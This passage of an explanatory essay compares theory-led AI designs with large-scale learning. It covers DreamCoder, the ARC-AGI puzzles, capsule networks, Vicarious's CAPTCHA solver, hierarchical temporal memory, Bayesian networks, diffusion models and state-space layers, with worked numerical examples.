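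In the next phase, "abstraction", DreamCoder looks for pieces that the solutions have in common and adds them to a library as new commands. It adds a piece only if this reduces the combined length of the library and the solutions. For example, two programs that each contain the same 20-symbol fragment and 3 symbols of their own take 46 symbols together. Storing the fragment once in the library under a one-symbol name reduces the total to 20 + 2 × 4 = 28. With only one program, naming the fragment would raise the total from 23 to 24, so DreamCoder wouldn't add it. The system also considers different ways of writing each program, so it can find common pieces even when they look different in the original solutions.

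In the "dreaming" phase, DreamCoder trains the neural network. A hundred tasks are far too few, so it makes up more by running random programs from its library. Half of the training uses these invented tasks and half uses the real ones.

The library speeds up the search by making programs shorter, and the network does so by narrowing the choice of commands at each step. As an illustration, if a program needs 32 commands and there are 10 choices for each, there are 10³² possible programs. If a richer library of 30 commands cuts the program to 5 commands, there are about 24 million. If the network then narrows each choice to 5 likely commands, 3,125 remain. In a real example, DreamCoder learned to filter a list, used that to find the largest number, used that to find the nth largest, and used that to sort. The finished sorting program has five function calls, and the search found it in under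 ten minutes. Written in the original commands, it has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years.

On 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with ten minutes for each problem. Under the competition's limit of an hour on eight processors, it solved 91 problems (84.3%), against 89 (82.4%) for the best entrant. DreamCoder used one learned library for all the problems, whereas the entrant had a separate hand-made library for each. In another test, DreamCoder learned 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical examples, after working out the basics of vector algebra.

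DreamCoder usually trained for about a day on 20 to 100 processors, which is a modest amount of computation. In the most ambitious experiment, it started with little more than the commands of a 1959 programming language and took five days on 64 processors, or nearly a year of processor time, to solve 20 beginner's programming exercises. A first-year student does the same in a few weeks. Ellis and colleagues concluded that learning everything from scratch was unlikely to be the best route to AI, and recommended building in more knowledge.

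They also acknowledged that their tasks suited "crisp symbolic forms" and that much real data is messier. Program induction does have a lasting use in one tidy domain, text formatting in spreadsheets. Given an example in which "Alan Turing" becomes "A.T.", a feature in Microsoft Excel infers a program and uses it to turn "Grace Hopper" into "G.H."

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The most direct contest between program induction and large-scale learning began in 2019, when François Chollet, then at Google, published a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change that follows a rule, such as keeping only the largest shape or continuing a line until it hits a wall. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles use concepts nearly everyone has, such as counting and movement. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports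 that two people who tried the hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

Chollet argued that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system learns to solve new problems, not the number of problems it can already solve. Case and Danger summarise his reasoning in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Brute force could solve any task given unlimited resources, so skill alone proves little. Chollet thought that existing machine learning, including deep learning, had no way to approach his puzzles, because no two share a rule and each comes with only a few examples. He suggested program synthesis instead. A person would write a language of basic grid operations, and a computer would search for programs that reproduced the examples, favouring simple ones and reusing pieces that had worked before.

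Johan Sokrates Wind won the first public contest, in 2020, with a program that tried combinations of hand-written grid operations. It solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, and neural networks solved far fewer. This result seemed to support Chollet, but the program had no learned library or neural guide. It relied mostly on fast brute-force search, which he had wanted his puzzles to defeat.

Search kept its lead until about 2024, when neural networks that kept training while they worked on each puzzle passed 50%. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on most of the public practice puzzles, so the format was not new to it. Even so, o3 did what Chollet had expected deep learning could not do. He was right about the systems of 2019, and later, larger language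 models also did badly until developers trained them to reason.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the contest, released a harder version in March 2025. ARC-AGI-2 leaves out puzzles that brute force can solve, and most of its puzzles combine two or more rules. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that the released version of o3 got 3.0% on its medium setting, against 60% for an average person. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) compared 82 approaches and found that program synthesis, neural networks and hybrids all lost between half and two thirds of their scores, so the harder puzzles did not hurt only the search programs. The comparison shows no sign that programs extrapolate better than networks, which is the advantage expected of them.

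AI models soon did well on the new test too, passing the average person's score, although *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cautions that the 100% often quoted for humans means only that at least two people solved some part of every puzzle. Entries in the annual contest have to run offline on limited hardware, which excludes the largest models. The winning score was 24.03% in 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it was 91.25% in the results of December 4, 2026, and that four teams exceeded 85%.

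ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover.

| ARC-AGI-3, hidden games | Standard set-up | Set-up that preserves the model's reasoning between moves |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, March 2026 | 0.51% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.78% | |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | 81.2% | |
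| GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Large-scale learning has therefore overtaken hand-built program search on the puzzles that its leading advocate designed to expose the weakness of large-scale learning.

### AlexNot and the price of a puzzle

Half of Chollet's argument was about efficiency, which scores don't measure. Case and Danger's AlexNot (2026) contains no neural network. It searches for programs that compress a puzzle's examples, using an evolutionary method that varies and recombines promising candidates. Hand-written pattern-matchers guide the search. The system produces a range of possible answers with approximate probabilities, and people can read every step.

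AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 puzzles (13.33%) in the public ARC-AGI-2 set. Each puzzle took 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035, so the whole set cost less than half a cent. Case and Danger compare AlexNot with the leading contest entries of 2025, which scored 24.03%, 16.53% and 12.64% (ARC Prize, 2025), and put its cost at less than a five-thousandth of theirs. The comparison somewhat favors AlexNot because the 2025 scores come from hidden puzzles, whereas anyone can study the public ones while designing a system.

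The combined result is better evidence because it comes from the contest's own leaderboard. Case and Danger ran AlexNot alongside NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, and the pair scored 31.53%. NVARC had won with 24.03%, though perhaps on different puzzles, so the seven-point gain is approximate. The gain suggests that the two systems fail on different puzzles. Within the year, however, the best contest entry had reached almost three times the pair's score. AlexNot's efficiency matters only if it can also solve the puzzles, and for most of them nobody knows whether more computing time would be enough.

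The preference for short descriptions doesn't require symbolic programs. *CompressARC*, the system in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), is a neural network with only 76,000 parameters. It trains from scratch on each puzzle, adjusting its weights to find the shortest description of that puzzle. It solved 20% of the original evaluation puzzles without hand-written grid operations, about the same share as Wind's program had solved of the hidden puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored about 4%, according to ARC Prize.

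Case and Danger used Anthropic's Claude models to help write AlexNot's code, and they do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. In the longer term, they propose that language models turn their own skills into readable programs.

### Language models as program writers

Some defenders of program induction say it has been vindicated, because language models now solve many of these problems by writing programs and checking them. There is good evidence that this method helps. In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each original ARC-AGI puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. This solved 50% of the public set, compared with less than 10% when the model answered directly.

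The effect was even larger on ARC-AGI-3. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35% with no change to its weights. Part of the gain came from replaying games with low scores and keeping the better result, but that is very unlikely to explain the full 82 points.

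The procedure closely resembles DreamCoder's wake phase, in which a neural network proposes programs and the computer runs them and discards those that fail the examples. The language model replaces DreamCoder's small network, which had been trained on invented tasks. SOAR, a system from 2025, resembles DreamCoder even more closely because it retrains a language model on the model's own attempts at writing programs. ARC Prize reports a score of up to 52% for SOAR on the original puzzles, with no hand-made language.

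The Bayesian half of the theory has mostly disappeared, though. In Greenblatt's method, the language model's tendency to write the kind of program that people write takes the place of a prior calculated from program length. If the first four numbers are 16, 8, 2 and 64, a model suggests powers of two because the idea is common in its training data, whether or not it is short in some chosen language. This solves the problem of finding a good language, which had held the approach back for decades, but it takes an enormous amount of human text and code. Lake and colleagues had wanted a system that could learn from a single example after seeing five alphabets, while the language models that can learn from a few examples have been trained on a large part of what people have written.

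The claim is weaker still for models that solve puzzles without running any code. Chollet suggested in December 2024 that o3 was in effect searching for programs written in ordinary language in its chain of reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a model that similarly turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. This supports the cognitive scientists' view that good learners build explicit models of how things work. But Astra learned to do this, and nobody derived its design from Bayes' rule. If any orderly chain of reasoning counts as a program, no result could count against the theory, because every successful reasoner would confirm it.

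"Absorbed" is the fairest label for Bayesian program induction. Proposing programs and testing them has become a standard technique for language models, and it still produces answers that people can read and a computer can run. The length-based prior and the hand-built languages survive mainly in systems such as AlexNot. The 2015 work promised human-like learning from little experience, but the systems that now lead on these puzzles did not get there by learning that way.

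## Capsule networks, Vicarious and hierarchical temporal memory

Like Bayesian program learning, which was built on a theory of how people think, three other designs drew on theories of how people see or how the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, is organised. Their inventors also promised that the designs would need far less data. One of these inventors was Geoffrey Hinton, whose students had built AlexNet.

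### Hinton's objection to pooling

Convolutional networks often use max-pooling, which keeps the strongest filter response in each small region of a picture and discards its exact position. This helps the network tolerate small shifts but loses information about how parts fit together. A network that detects two eyes, a nose and a mouth may label a picture as a face even if the mouth is on the forehead. De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte and colleagues call this the Picasso problem in *Learning with Capsules* (2022). Hinton called pooling "a big mistake" and the fact that it works so well "a disaster", as quoted in KDnuggets' *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything* (2014).

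Hinton's alternative was the capsule, a group of units whose outputs form a vector. The vector's length gives the probability that a particular object or part is present. Its direction encodes the pose (position, size and orientation) and other properties, such as the thickness of a pen stroke. Tilting the picture should change the direction but not the length.

*Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) argued that capsule networks would need much less training data than convolutional networks. Convolution automatically handles shifts in position, but not rotation, scaling or stretching. To cover ten settings for each of four such changes, a convolutional network would need 10,000 versions of every filter, or a similar increase in training examples. A capsule network instead learns a matrix that relates the pose of a part, such as a nose, to the pose of the whole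 face. That relation is the same from every viewpoint, so in theory the network can recognise a face at an angle that never appeared in training.

### Routing by agreement

Each capsule multiplies its vector by such matrices to predict the pose of every object it might belong to. If the nose and the mouth predict the same face at the same angle, they probably do belong to one face. The network finds these agreements by repeating four steps, where uᵢⱼ is the prediction of part i for object j and every bᵢⱼ starts at zero:

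cᵢⱼ = exp(bᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(bᵢₖ)

sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ uᵢⱼ

vⱼ = sⱼ ‖sⱼ‖ / (1 + ‖sⱼ‖²)

add vⱼ · uᵢⱼ to bᵢⱼ

The first step divides each part's output among the possible objects, and the second adds up the predictions that reach each object. The third shrinks the total to a length below 1, so that the length can serve as a probability. The fourth strengthens a part's link to any object whose vector matches the part's prediction.

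Suppose a nose and a mouth could belong to a face or a vase, and each prediction is a single number. Both parts predict 1 for the face, but for the vase one predicts 1 and the other −1. The vase's total is always zero, while the face gains in each round:

| Round | Share of each part's output sent to the face | Length of the face's vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

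Sabour and colleagues recommended three rounds, because they found that more rounds tended to make the network overfit its training data.

### From digits to photographs

"Dynamic Routing Between Capsules" tested a network called CapsNet on ordinary MNIST digits, on pairs of heavily overlapping digits, and on affNIST, a set of digits that have been rotated, stretched and shifted. For the affNIST test, CapsNet had trained only on shifted digits.

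| Error rate, 2017 | CapsNet | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.25% | 0.39% |
| Overlapping digits | 5.2% | 8.1% |
| affNIST | 21% | 34% |

CapsNet also had fewer than half as many parameters as the network it was compared with on the first two tests. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, seven capsule networks combined had an error rate of 10.6%, about the same as the first convolutional networks tried on them. The best convolutional networks of 2017 had error rates below 3%. Sabour and colleagues blamed the backgrounds, because a capsule network works best when it can account for everything in an image, and backgrounds in photographs vary too much for that.

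"Dynamic Routing Between Capsules" says there are "fundamental representational reasons" to think capsules a better approach, but that they probably need many more small insights to beat a mature technology. The paper set no deadline, but Hinton told an audience in 2017 not to believe in capsules until they worked on large data sets.

The advantage on small data sets depended on which network CapsNet was compared with. *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (Gu, Tresp and Hu, 2021) points out that the 2017 comparison network lacked global average pooling, a standard component that averages each filter's responses over the whole image. A simple convolutional network with this component classified 94% of affNIST correctly, against 79% for CapsNet, with fewer than half the parameters. Capsules were supposed to provide robustness by avoiding pooling, but a kind of pooling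 supplied much of it. Removing the routing from CapsNet raised its score to 82%.

Routing did help on overlapping digits, where the network with average pooling did much worse than CapsNet. But a different convolutional network, with larger filters, beat CapsNet by 97.1% to 95.2%. Gu and colleagues found no single convolutional network that won every test, so capsules kept some advantage as an all-round design. Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues (2023) found in *RobCaps* that their capsule networks withstood distortions and deliberately misleading images better than a traditional convolutional network of similar size, although routing again contributed little.

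Capsule networks failed Hinton's own test. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best capsule design reached 60.07% accuracy on ImageNet, against 90.88% for the best transformer. A single AlexNet reached about 59% in 2012.

Mitterreiter and colleagues then trained 121 versions of CapsNet to test whether the parts and wholes described by the theory appeared. In their main experiment, capsules in the middle layers sent their output to nearly the same destinations whatever the image showed. Contrary to the theory, distorting the image also changed the lengths of the vectors. In the fourth layer, 63% of the capsules were "dead", with outputs close to zero for every image. Training could not revive them, because the correction to a capsule's weights is proportional to its output, and the correction to its output is proportional to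 its weights. Adding layers produced more dead capsules, whereas ordinary networks had improved greatly with depth.

Hinton moved on to GLOM, which combines ideas from capsules and transformers but has no routing (Hinton, 2021). He called it an "imaginary system". Capsules still have a small niche. *Multiple Additive Neural Networks for Structured and Unstructured Data* (2026) uses them because they work well on small data sets, and *Multi-Scale Fruit Capsules* (2026) uses them to recognise fruit in collections of up to about 55,000 images, slightly smaller than MNIST's training set.

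### Vicarious and the CAPTCHAs

Vicarious, a Californian company that Dileep George co-founded in 2010, announced in 2013 that its neuroscience-inspired software could solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to keep out automated programs. It published no method, and according to Live Science, critics wanted a peer-reviewed paper before they would believe the claim. In a 2014 question-and-answer session reproduced by FastML, Yann LeCun called Vicarious "mostly hype" and said its demonstration was far behind ordinary convolutional networks. He had a point about accuracy, because Google researchers had already used a convolutional network trained on millions of images to solve a reported 99.8% of the hardest puzzles in reCAPTCHA, the most popular CAPTCHA system.

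*A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency* (George, Lehrach and colleagues, October 2017) presented the recursive cortical network (RCN). On its website, Vicarious contrasted RCN's "scaffolding", the structure it has before any training, with the preference in deep learning for learning from scratch.

The model's main built-in structure is the separation of contours from surfaces. One part describes an object's outline as a hierarchy, in which short edges form corners and curves, and these form letters. Another part describes the colour or texture inside the outline. A model that has learned the outline of an A can therefore recognise a red or striped A without having seen one. Pieces of the outline can move slightly, but links between neighbouring pieces keep the line from breaking up.

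To read an image, RCN looks for the most probable combination of letters and positions. There are far too many combinations to check individually, so it uses message passing, in which each part of the model sends its neighbours a score for each of their options. Suppose two neighbouring pieces of a contour may each have moved left or right. Based on the image alone, the first piece scores 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right, and the second scores 0.4 for left and 0.6 for right. The link between them scores 0.9 if they move the same way and 0.1 if they do not. The best scores the first piece can send the second are then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for left and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for right. Multiplying these by the second piece's own scores gives 0.324 for left and 0.054 for right, so left is now the better option for the second piece, although its own evidence slightly favoured right. RCN passes such messages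 up the hierarchy to suggest letters and back down to check whether each suggestion explains the edges, which lets it separate overlapping letters.

RCN solved 66.6% of reCAPTCHAs and more than half of the CAPTCHAs from three other systems. Security researchers consider a CAPTCHA broken if a program can solve 1%, so Vicarious had delivered what it announced in 2013. The well-known 300-fold reduction in training data came from a different test, reading words in photographs. On that test, RCN beat the best neural network by about two percentage points, with about 26,000 training images instead of 7.9 million. A New York Times article carried by the Las Vegas Sun (2018) generalized this to the claim that the technology used data 300 times more efficiently than deep learning.

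These were successes on the measure Vicarious cared about. Computer Vision News (2018) described as impressive how well a system built entirely on methods from before 2006 did. But letters suit RCN unusually well because they are few and have crisp outlines. A dog's outline, by contrast, changes with every movement, and its fur matters as much as its shape for recognizing it. Vicarious never showed comparable results on an image collection such as ImageNet.

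The 2018 article presented Vicarious, whose investors included Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg, as a leading example of the search for alternatives to deep learning. By then the company was developing robots. Alphabet's robotics company Intrinsic bought it in 2022, and George and some of the researchers joined DeepMind, a major centre of large-scale learning. RCN led for a time on a narrow task, but no one has extended that lead to general vision.

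### Hierarchical temporal memory

George had earlier helped found Numenta, the company behind hierarchical temporal memory (HTM). Its main founder was Jeff Hawkins, who had made a fortune from the Palm handheld computer. Hawkins argued in his 2004 book *On Intelligence* that the whole neocortex runs one basic algorithm, which stores sequences and uses them to predict what comes next. He also argued that engineers could build intelligent machines by copying this algorithm. Numenta began in 2005 with the aim of reverse-engineering the human neocortex, according to the Computer History Museum's *Jeff Hawkins*.

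HTM represents each input as a sparse code, in which only a few units are active. A typical version has 2,048 columns of cells and activates 40 of them at a time, which allows about 10⁸⁴ different codes. Two random codes share fewer than one active column on average. If noise changes 10 of a code's 40 active columns, the other 30 still match, so the system can still recognise the code easily.

Each column contains several cells, which HTM uses to remember context. Suppose it has learned the sequences A-B-C-D and X-B-C-Y. The letter B always activates the same columns, but it activates different cells in them after A than after X. The same is true of C, so the cells active at C show whether D or Y should come next. A cell becomes ready to fire when enough of the cells that usually precede it are active, which amounts to a prediction that its column will receive input. The connections behind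 that prediction grow stronger if it is right and weaker if it is wrong. HTM learns continuously, without gradient descent or a separate training phase.

HTM can also detect anomalies. If the system predicted only 30 of the 40 columns that became active, a quarter of the input was unexpected. In 2015 Numenta released a benchmark it had designed for this task, with data such as server loads and machine temperatures. In the company's 2017 results, HTM came first with 70.1 points out of 100, compared with 69.9 for another program and 47.1 for Twitter's detector. In 2020 Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh argued that this and similar benchmarks contained wrong labels and trivially easy problems. In a separate comparison on demand for New York taxis, Numenta's researchers found HTM about as accurate as a standard recurrent neural network and quicker to adjust when the pattern changed.

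HTM found a niche in monitoring streams of data but did not become a working general theory of intelligence. In 2014 LeCun had said that Numenta got more publicity than it deserved. He suggested a test for people who claimed to have worked out how the brain functions: "Ask them what error rate they get on MNIST or ImageNet." The test was a little unfair to HTM, which Hawkins had designed for sequences rather than still images, but no comparable result on speech or language appeared either. One of Numenta's ideas, sparsity, was partly absorbed into ordinary neural networks when the company later used it to make them run faster.

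Hawkins has since revised the theory. His 2021 book *A Thousand Brains* proposes that thousands of cortical columns each learn their own models of objects. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) presents Monty, a system based on this idea, as an "alternative, complementary" form of AI. Each of Monty's modules moves a sensor over an object, records which features it finds at which locations, and compares the record with objects it knows. The modules then pool their conclusions, much as several fingers touching a mug can identify it faster than one.

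Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thousand-Brains Systems* that this design learns quickly and can keep learning. Their tests used 77 household objects, enough to try out the principle but far short of the range a general vision model recognises. The Thousand Brains Project is now an independent nonprofit with some funding from the Gates Foundation, according to its *tbp.monty* page. Its outline of plans for 2026, *2025/12* (2025), still lists minimal training data among the approach's attractions. More than twenty years after *On Intelligence*, the promise of general machine intelligence from cortical principles remains unfulfilled.

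### Were the tests fair?

Defenders can reply that nobody ever ran these designs at the scale of their rivals or on hardware that suited them. The best evidence comes from Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google, who tried to build fast capsule networks and described the difficulties in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019). De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues note that Barham and Isard's capsule model needed about a quarter of the arithmetic and a sixteenth of the parameters of their convolutional network, yet was much slower and ran out of memory at much smaller sizes.

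The cause was the software for graphics cards and other AI chips. Engineers had tuned a small set of operations that popular networks use, and capsules need different ones. Capsules ran reasonably well on an ordinary processor. Barham and Isard found that the fastest method on AI chips was to build the capsule operations from existing ones, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary. Tools that generate new operations automatically did not solve the problem. In one trial, an hour's search produced a version of ordinary convolution that was eight times slower than the hand-tuned one.

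This is good evidence that counting arithmetic operations understates how much computing time capsule experiments took, and it may explain why few people tried to scale capsules up. One could make a similar case for HTM, whose scattered connections also run poorly on graphics cards. But slow software does not explain why capsules lost to simple convolutional networks on digits, where everyone had enough computing power to train them, or why so many capsules became inactive in small networks. Capsules are also slow partly because of their design. By Mitterreiter and colleagues' formulas, routing 1,000 capsules of 64 numbers each takes about 60 times as many operations as attention, the corresponding step in a transformer.

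Some engineers have designed hardware for capsule networks. In *CapsAcc*, Marchisio, Hanif and Shafique (2018) designed a specialized chip and wrote that capsule networks had recently "overtaken traditional DNNs" (deep neural networks). *FastCaps* (2025) adapts capsule networks to reprogrammable chips, partly by removing weights and simplifying the routing. Both projects make trained networks run faster, but neither reduces the computation needed to train a large one, which a fair test of capsules at scale would require.

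## Theory-led ideas that succeeded

Several theory-led designs are now in wide use. Bayesian networks came from probability theory, diffusion models from physics, state-space layers from control engineering and a theory of memory, and proof checkers from logic. None of these four replaced large-scale learning, but diffusion models and state-space layers are now part of it.

### Bayesian networks

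MYCIN's certainty factors went wrong when clues overlapped or competed. Bayesian networks solved that problem. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows between variables, usually from causes to effects. Each variable has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its parents, the variables with arrows pointing to it. The probability of a complete situation is the product of one entry from each table:

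P(x₁, ..., xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × ... × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Suppose a car has a flat battery with probability 0.1 and, independently, an empty tank with probability 0.1. It fails to start if it has either problem, and only then. With these three variables, the formula becomes:

P(battery, tank, start) = P(battery) × P(tank) × P(start | battery, tank)

The car fails to start with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. If it doesn't start, the probability of a flat battery is 0.1 / 0.19, or about 53%. If the driver then finds the tank empty, the probability of a flat battery drops back to 10%, because the empty tank already explains the failure. A single MYCIN-style rule can't make that adjustment because its strength is fixed.

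The diagram also makes probability theory practical to use with many variables. A full probability table for 30 yes-or-no variables has more than a billion entries, but a network in which no variable has more than three parents needs at most 30 × 8 = 240 numbers.

Judea Pearl set out the method in his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Haigh's history in Communications of the ACM, said that leading researchers from both the logical and the neural-network camps adopted a probabilistic approach within a few years. Russell was not a neutral observer, since his 1995 textbook with Peter Norvig did much to spread that approach. But that textbook quickly became the standard undergraduate text around the world, which is some evidence for his claim.

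The method also won over people who funded AI research. *DARPA’s Role in Machine Learning* (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020) includes Daphne Koller's recollection of her time as a new professor at Stanford. DARPA, the American defence research agency, was funding work on large knowledge bases, nearly all of it based on symbolic logic. Koller persuaded the programme's manager to fund a probabilistic project as well. It handled uncertain links between people, places and organisations better, and DARPA included probabilistic methods in its next programme.

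Alspector and Dietterich trace Bayesian networks back to speech recognition. In the 1970s, one team at Carnegie Mellon University built Hearsay, a speech system in which many specialised components worked on a shared problem. James Baker and Raj Reddy built a rival, DRAGON, around a hidden Markov model, which is in effect a chain-shaped Bayesian network. In this model, each word depends on the word before it, and each sound depends on the current word. Developers estimated the model's probabilities from recordings, so this kind of Bayesian network was already a form of statistical learning.

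Chains are easy to compute with because a program can pass messages between neighbouring variables, much as Vicarious's vision system did with pieces of a contour, and the work grows only in proportion to the length of the chain. Networks in which several paths connect the same variables are much harder. In the worst case, the program has to add up the probabilities of every combination of the unknown variables, and each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations.

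In 1990 Greg Cooper proved that no method is likely to compute exact probabilities quickly in every Bayesian network. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. Each unknown in the puzzle becomes a coin toss, and a final variable is true only if the tosses satisfy all of the puzzle's conditions. The puzzle has a solution exactly when the final variable has a probability above zero. A method that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Users of large networks usually settle for approximate answers, for example from random sampling.

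Neural networks have since taken over speech and image recognition, but Bayesian networks have kept a niche in causal inference, the study of what would happen if somebody intervened. Suppose a hospital has these records for a drug:

| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Severe cases | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
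| All cases | 58 of 100 (58%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

The drug seems harmful overall, but only because doctors gave it mostly to severe cases. In the network, severity has arrows to both treatment and recovery. Pearl's method represents an intervention by deleting the arrow into treatment, because the researcher now decides who gets the drug. The probability of recovery is then:

P(recovery | do(drug)) = Σ P(severity) × P(recovery | drug, severity)

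Half of the patients have mild cases, so this gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70% with the drug and 60% without it, which means the drug helps.

A model trained only to predict recovery from who took the drug would correctly forecast worse results for those patients, but a doctor who relied on it would stop prescribing a useful drug. Epidemiologists and social scientists use these diagrams to decide which factors to adjust for. A person usually has to supply the diagram, which is the method's weak point. The records alone can't show that severity influences treatment rather than the reverse, and an important cause that nobody recorded can make the answer wrong.

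Bayesian networks overtook certainty factors, then, and more broadly the rule-based treatment of uncertainty. They did not overtake large-scale learning.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced the method in a 2015 paper, *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*. Non-equilibrium thermodynamics covers processes such as a drop of ink spreading through water. If each step of the spreading is small enough, the step that reverses it has the same simple mathematical form, a bell curve. A neural network can learn to undo the process one step at a time, which is much simpler than reversing it all at once.

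For images, the spreading consists of adding noise. After t steps, the noisy image is:

x_t = √ᾱ_t x₀ + √(1−ᾱ_t) ε

Here x₀ is the original image and ε is random noise from a standard bell curve. The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases, so the image fades and the noise grows. If a pixel has the value 0.5, ᾱ_t is 0.64 and the noise is −1, the noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2.

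The formula lets a developer jump straight to any amount of noise. In the version that became standard, each training step picks an image, a value of t and some noise, mixes them, and has the network predict the noise. The loss is the average of:

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

where ε_θ is the network's prediction. If the network predicts −0.9 for the pixel above, the squared error is 0.01. Solving the first formula for x₀ then gives (−0.2 + 0.54) / 0.8 = 0.425, close to the true 0.5. To generate a new image, a program starts with pure noise, removes a little of the noise that the network predicts, and repeats.

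The 2015 model worked on digits, textures and small photographs, but few people adopted it. Most of the interest was in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced a year earlier. In a GAN, one neural network makes images while a second tries to tell them from real ones. GANs could make sharp pictures, but their training was unstable, and they often produced too little variety.

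Diffusion needed several more ideas before it could compete. In 2019 Yang Song and Stefano Ermon reached a closely related method from another direction, by training a network to estimate, at many levels of noise, how to change an image slightly to make it more probable. In 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel combined the two lines of work, used a more modern network and introduced the noise-prediction loss. Later that year, Jiaming Song and colleagues found a way to skip most of the steps, which made generation 10 to 50 times faster.

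Ho and colleagues took their training task from the physics but chose the final loss by experiment. The 2015 derivation gives an upper limit on how improbable real images are under the model, and lowering that limit requires giving each noise level a particular weight in training. Ho and colleagues dropped the weights. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, this improved their model's Fréchet inception distance (FID), a measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, from 13.51 to 3.17. The limit got slightly worse, rising from 3.70 to 3.75 bits per colour value.

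In May 2021 Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol of OpenAI reported that diffusion models generated better images than GANs. On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, their model had an FID of 4.59, compared with 6.95 for the best GAN they tested against (lower is better). They had tuned and enlarged the network and added guidance, which uses a separate image classifier to steer each step towards the requested category. Robin Rombach and colleagues then reduced the computation needed by running the diffusion on a compressed version of each image. Their work led to Stable Diffusion, one of the systems that made image generation popular in 2022.

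Diffusion has since spread to video and science. AlphaFold 3, a 2024 system from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, uses it to place the atoms of proteins and other molecules. Diffusion is still strong in image generation but now has competition. The image generator that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in March 2025 instead builds pictures piece by piece, as a language model builds text.

Diffusion is the clearest example of a theory that succeeded by improving the task that large models are trained on. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed it as a better way to train flexible models on data, and the leading versions rely on very large networks and image collections. It was therefore never a principled alternative in the sense used here, and the GANs it overtook were also neural networks.

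### State-space layers

A transformer compares each word in a text with all the earlier ones, an operation called attention. The work of reading a text therefore grows with the square of its length. A state-space layer keeps a running summary of fixed size instead, so the work grows only in proportion to the length. Its equations are the ones that engineers have long used to describe circuits and aircraft:

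h′ = Ah + Bx

y = Ch

The input is x and the output is y. The state h is a list of numbers that serves as the summary, and h′ is its rate of change. The matrix A determines how the state changes on its own, B how the input affects it, and C how the layer computes the output from it.

A computer processes text in separate steps. In a small example, each step halves the old state and adds the new input. If the inputs are 1, 0, 0, the state is 1, then 0.5, then 0.25. Ten steps after the first input, less than a thousandth of it remains. With a poorly chosen A, the layer loses earlier inputs too fast to be useful.

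Albert Gu, Tri Dao and colleagues worked out a better choice in 2020 with a theory they called HiPPO. To preserve as much of the past as possible in a state of limited size, they had the state store the coefficients of the polynomial curve that best fits all the input so far. They then calculated how those coefficients must change as each new input arrives, which determines A and B.

In 2021 Gu, Karan Goel and Christopher Ré built S4 on this theory and found an efficient way to compute it. In one of their tests, a network received handwritten digits one pixel at a time, and replacing a random A with the one from HiPPO raised accuracy from 60% to 98%. In a much harder test called Path-X, a network receives an image as a string of 16,384 pixels and must determine whether a line connects two dots. S4 was correct 88% of the time, while earlier models had done no better than guessing.

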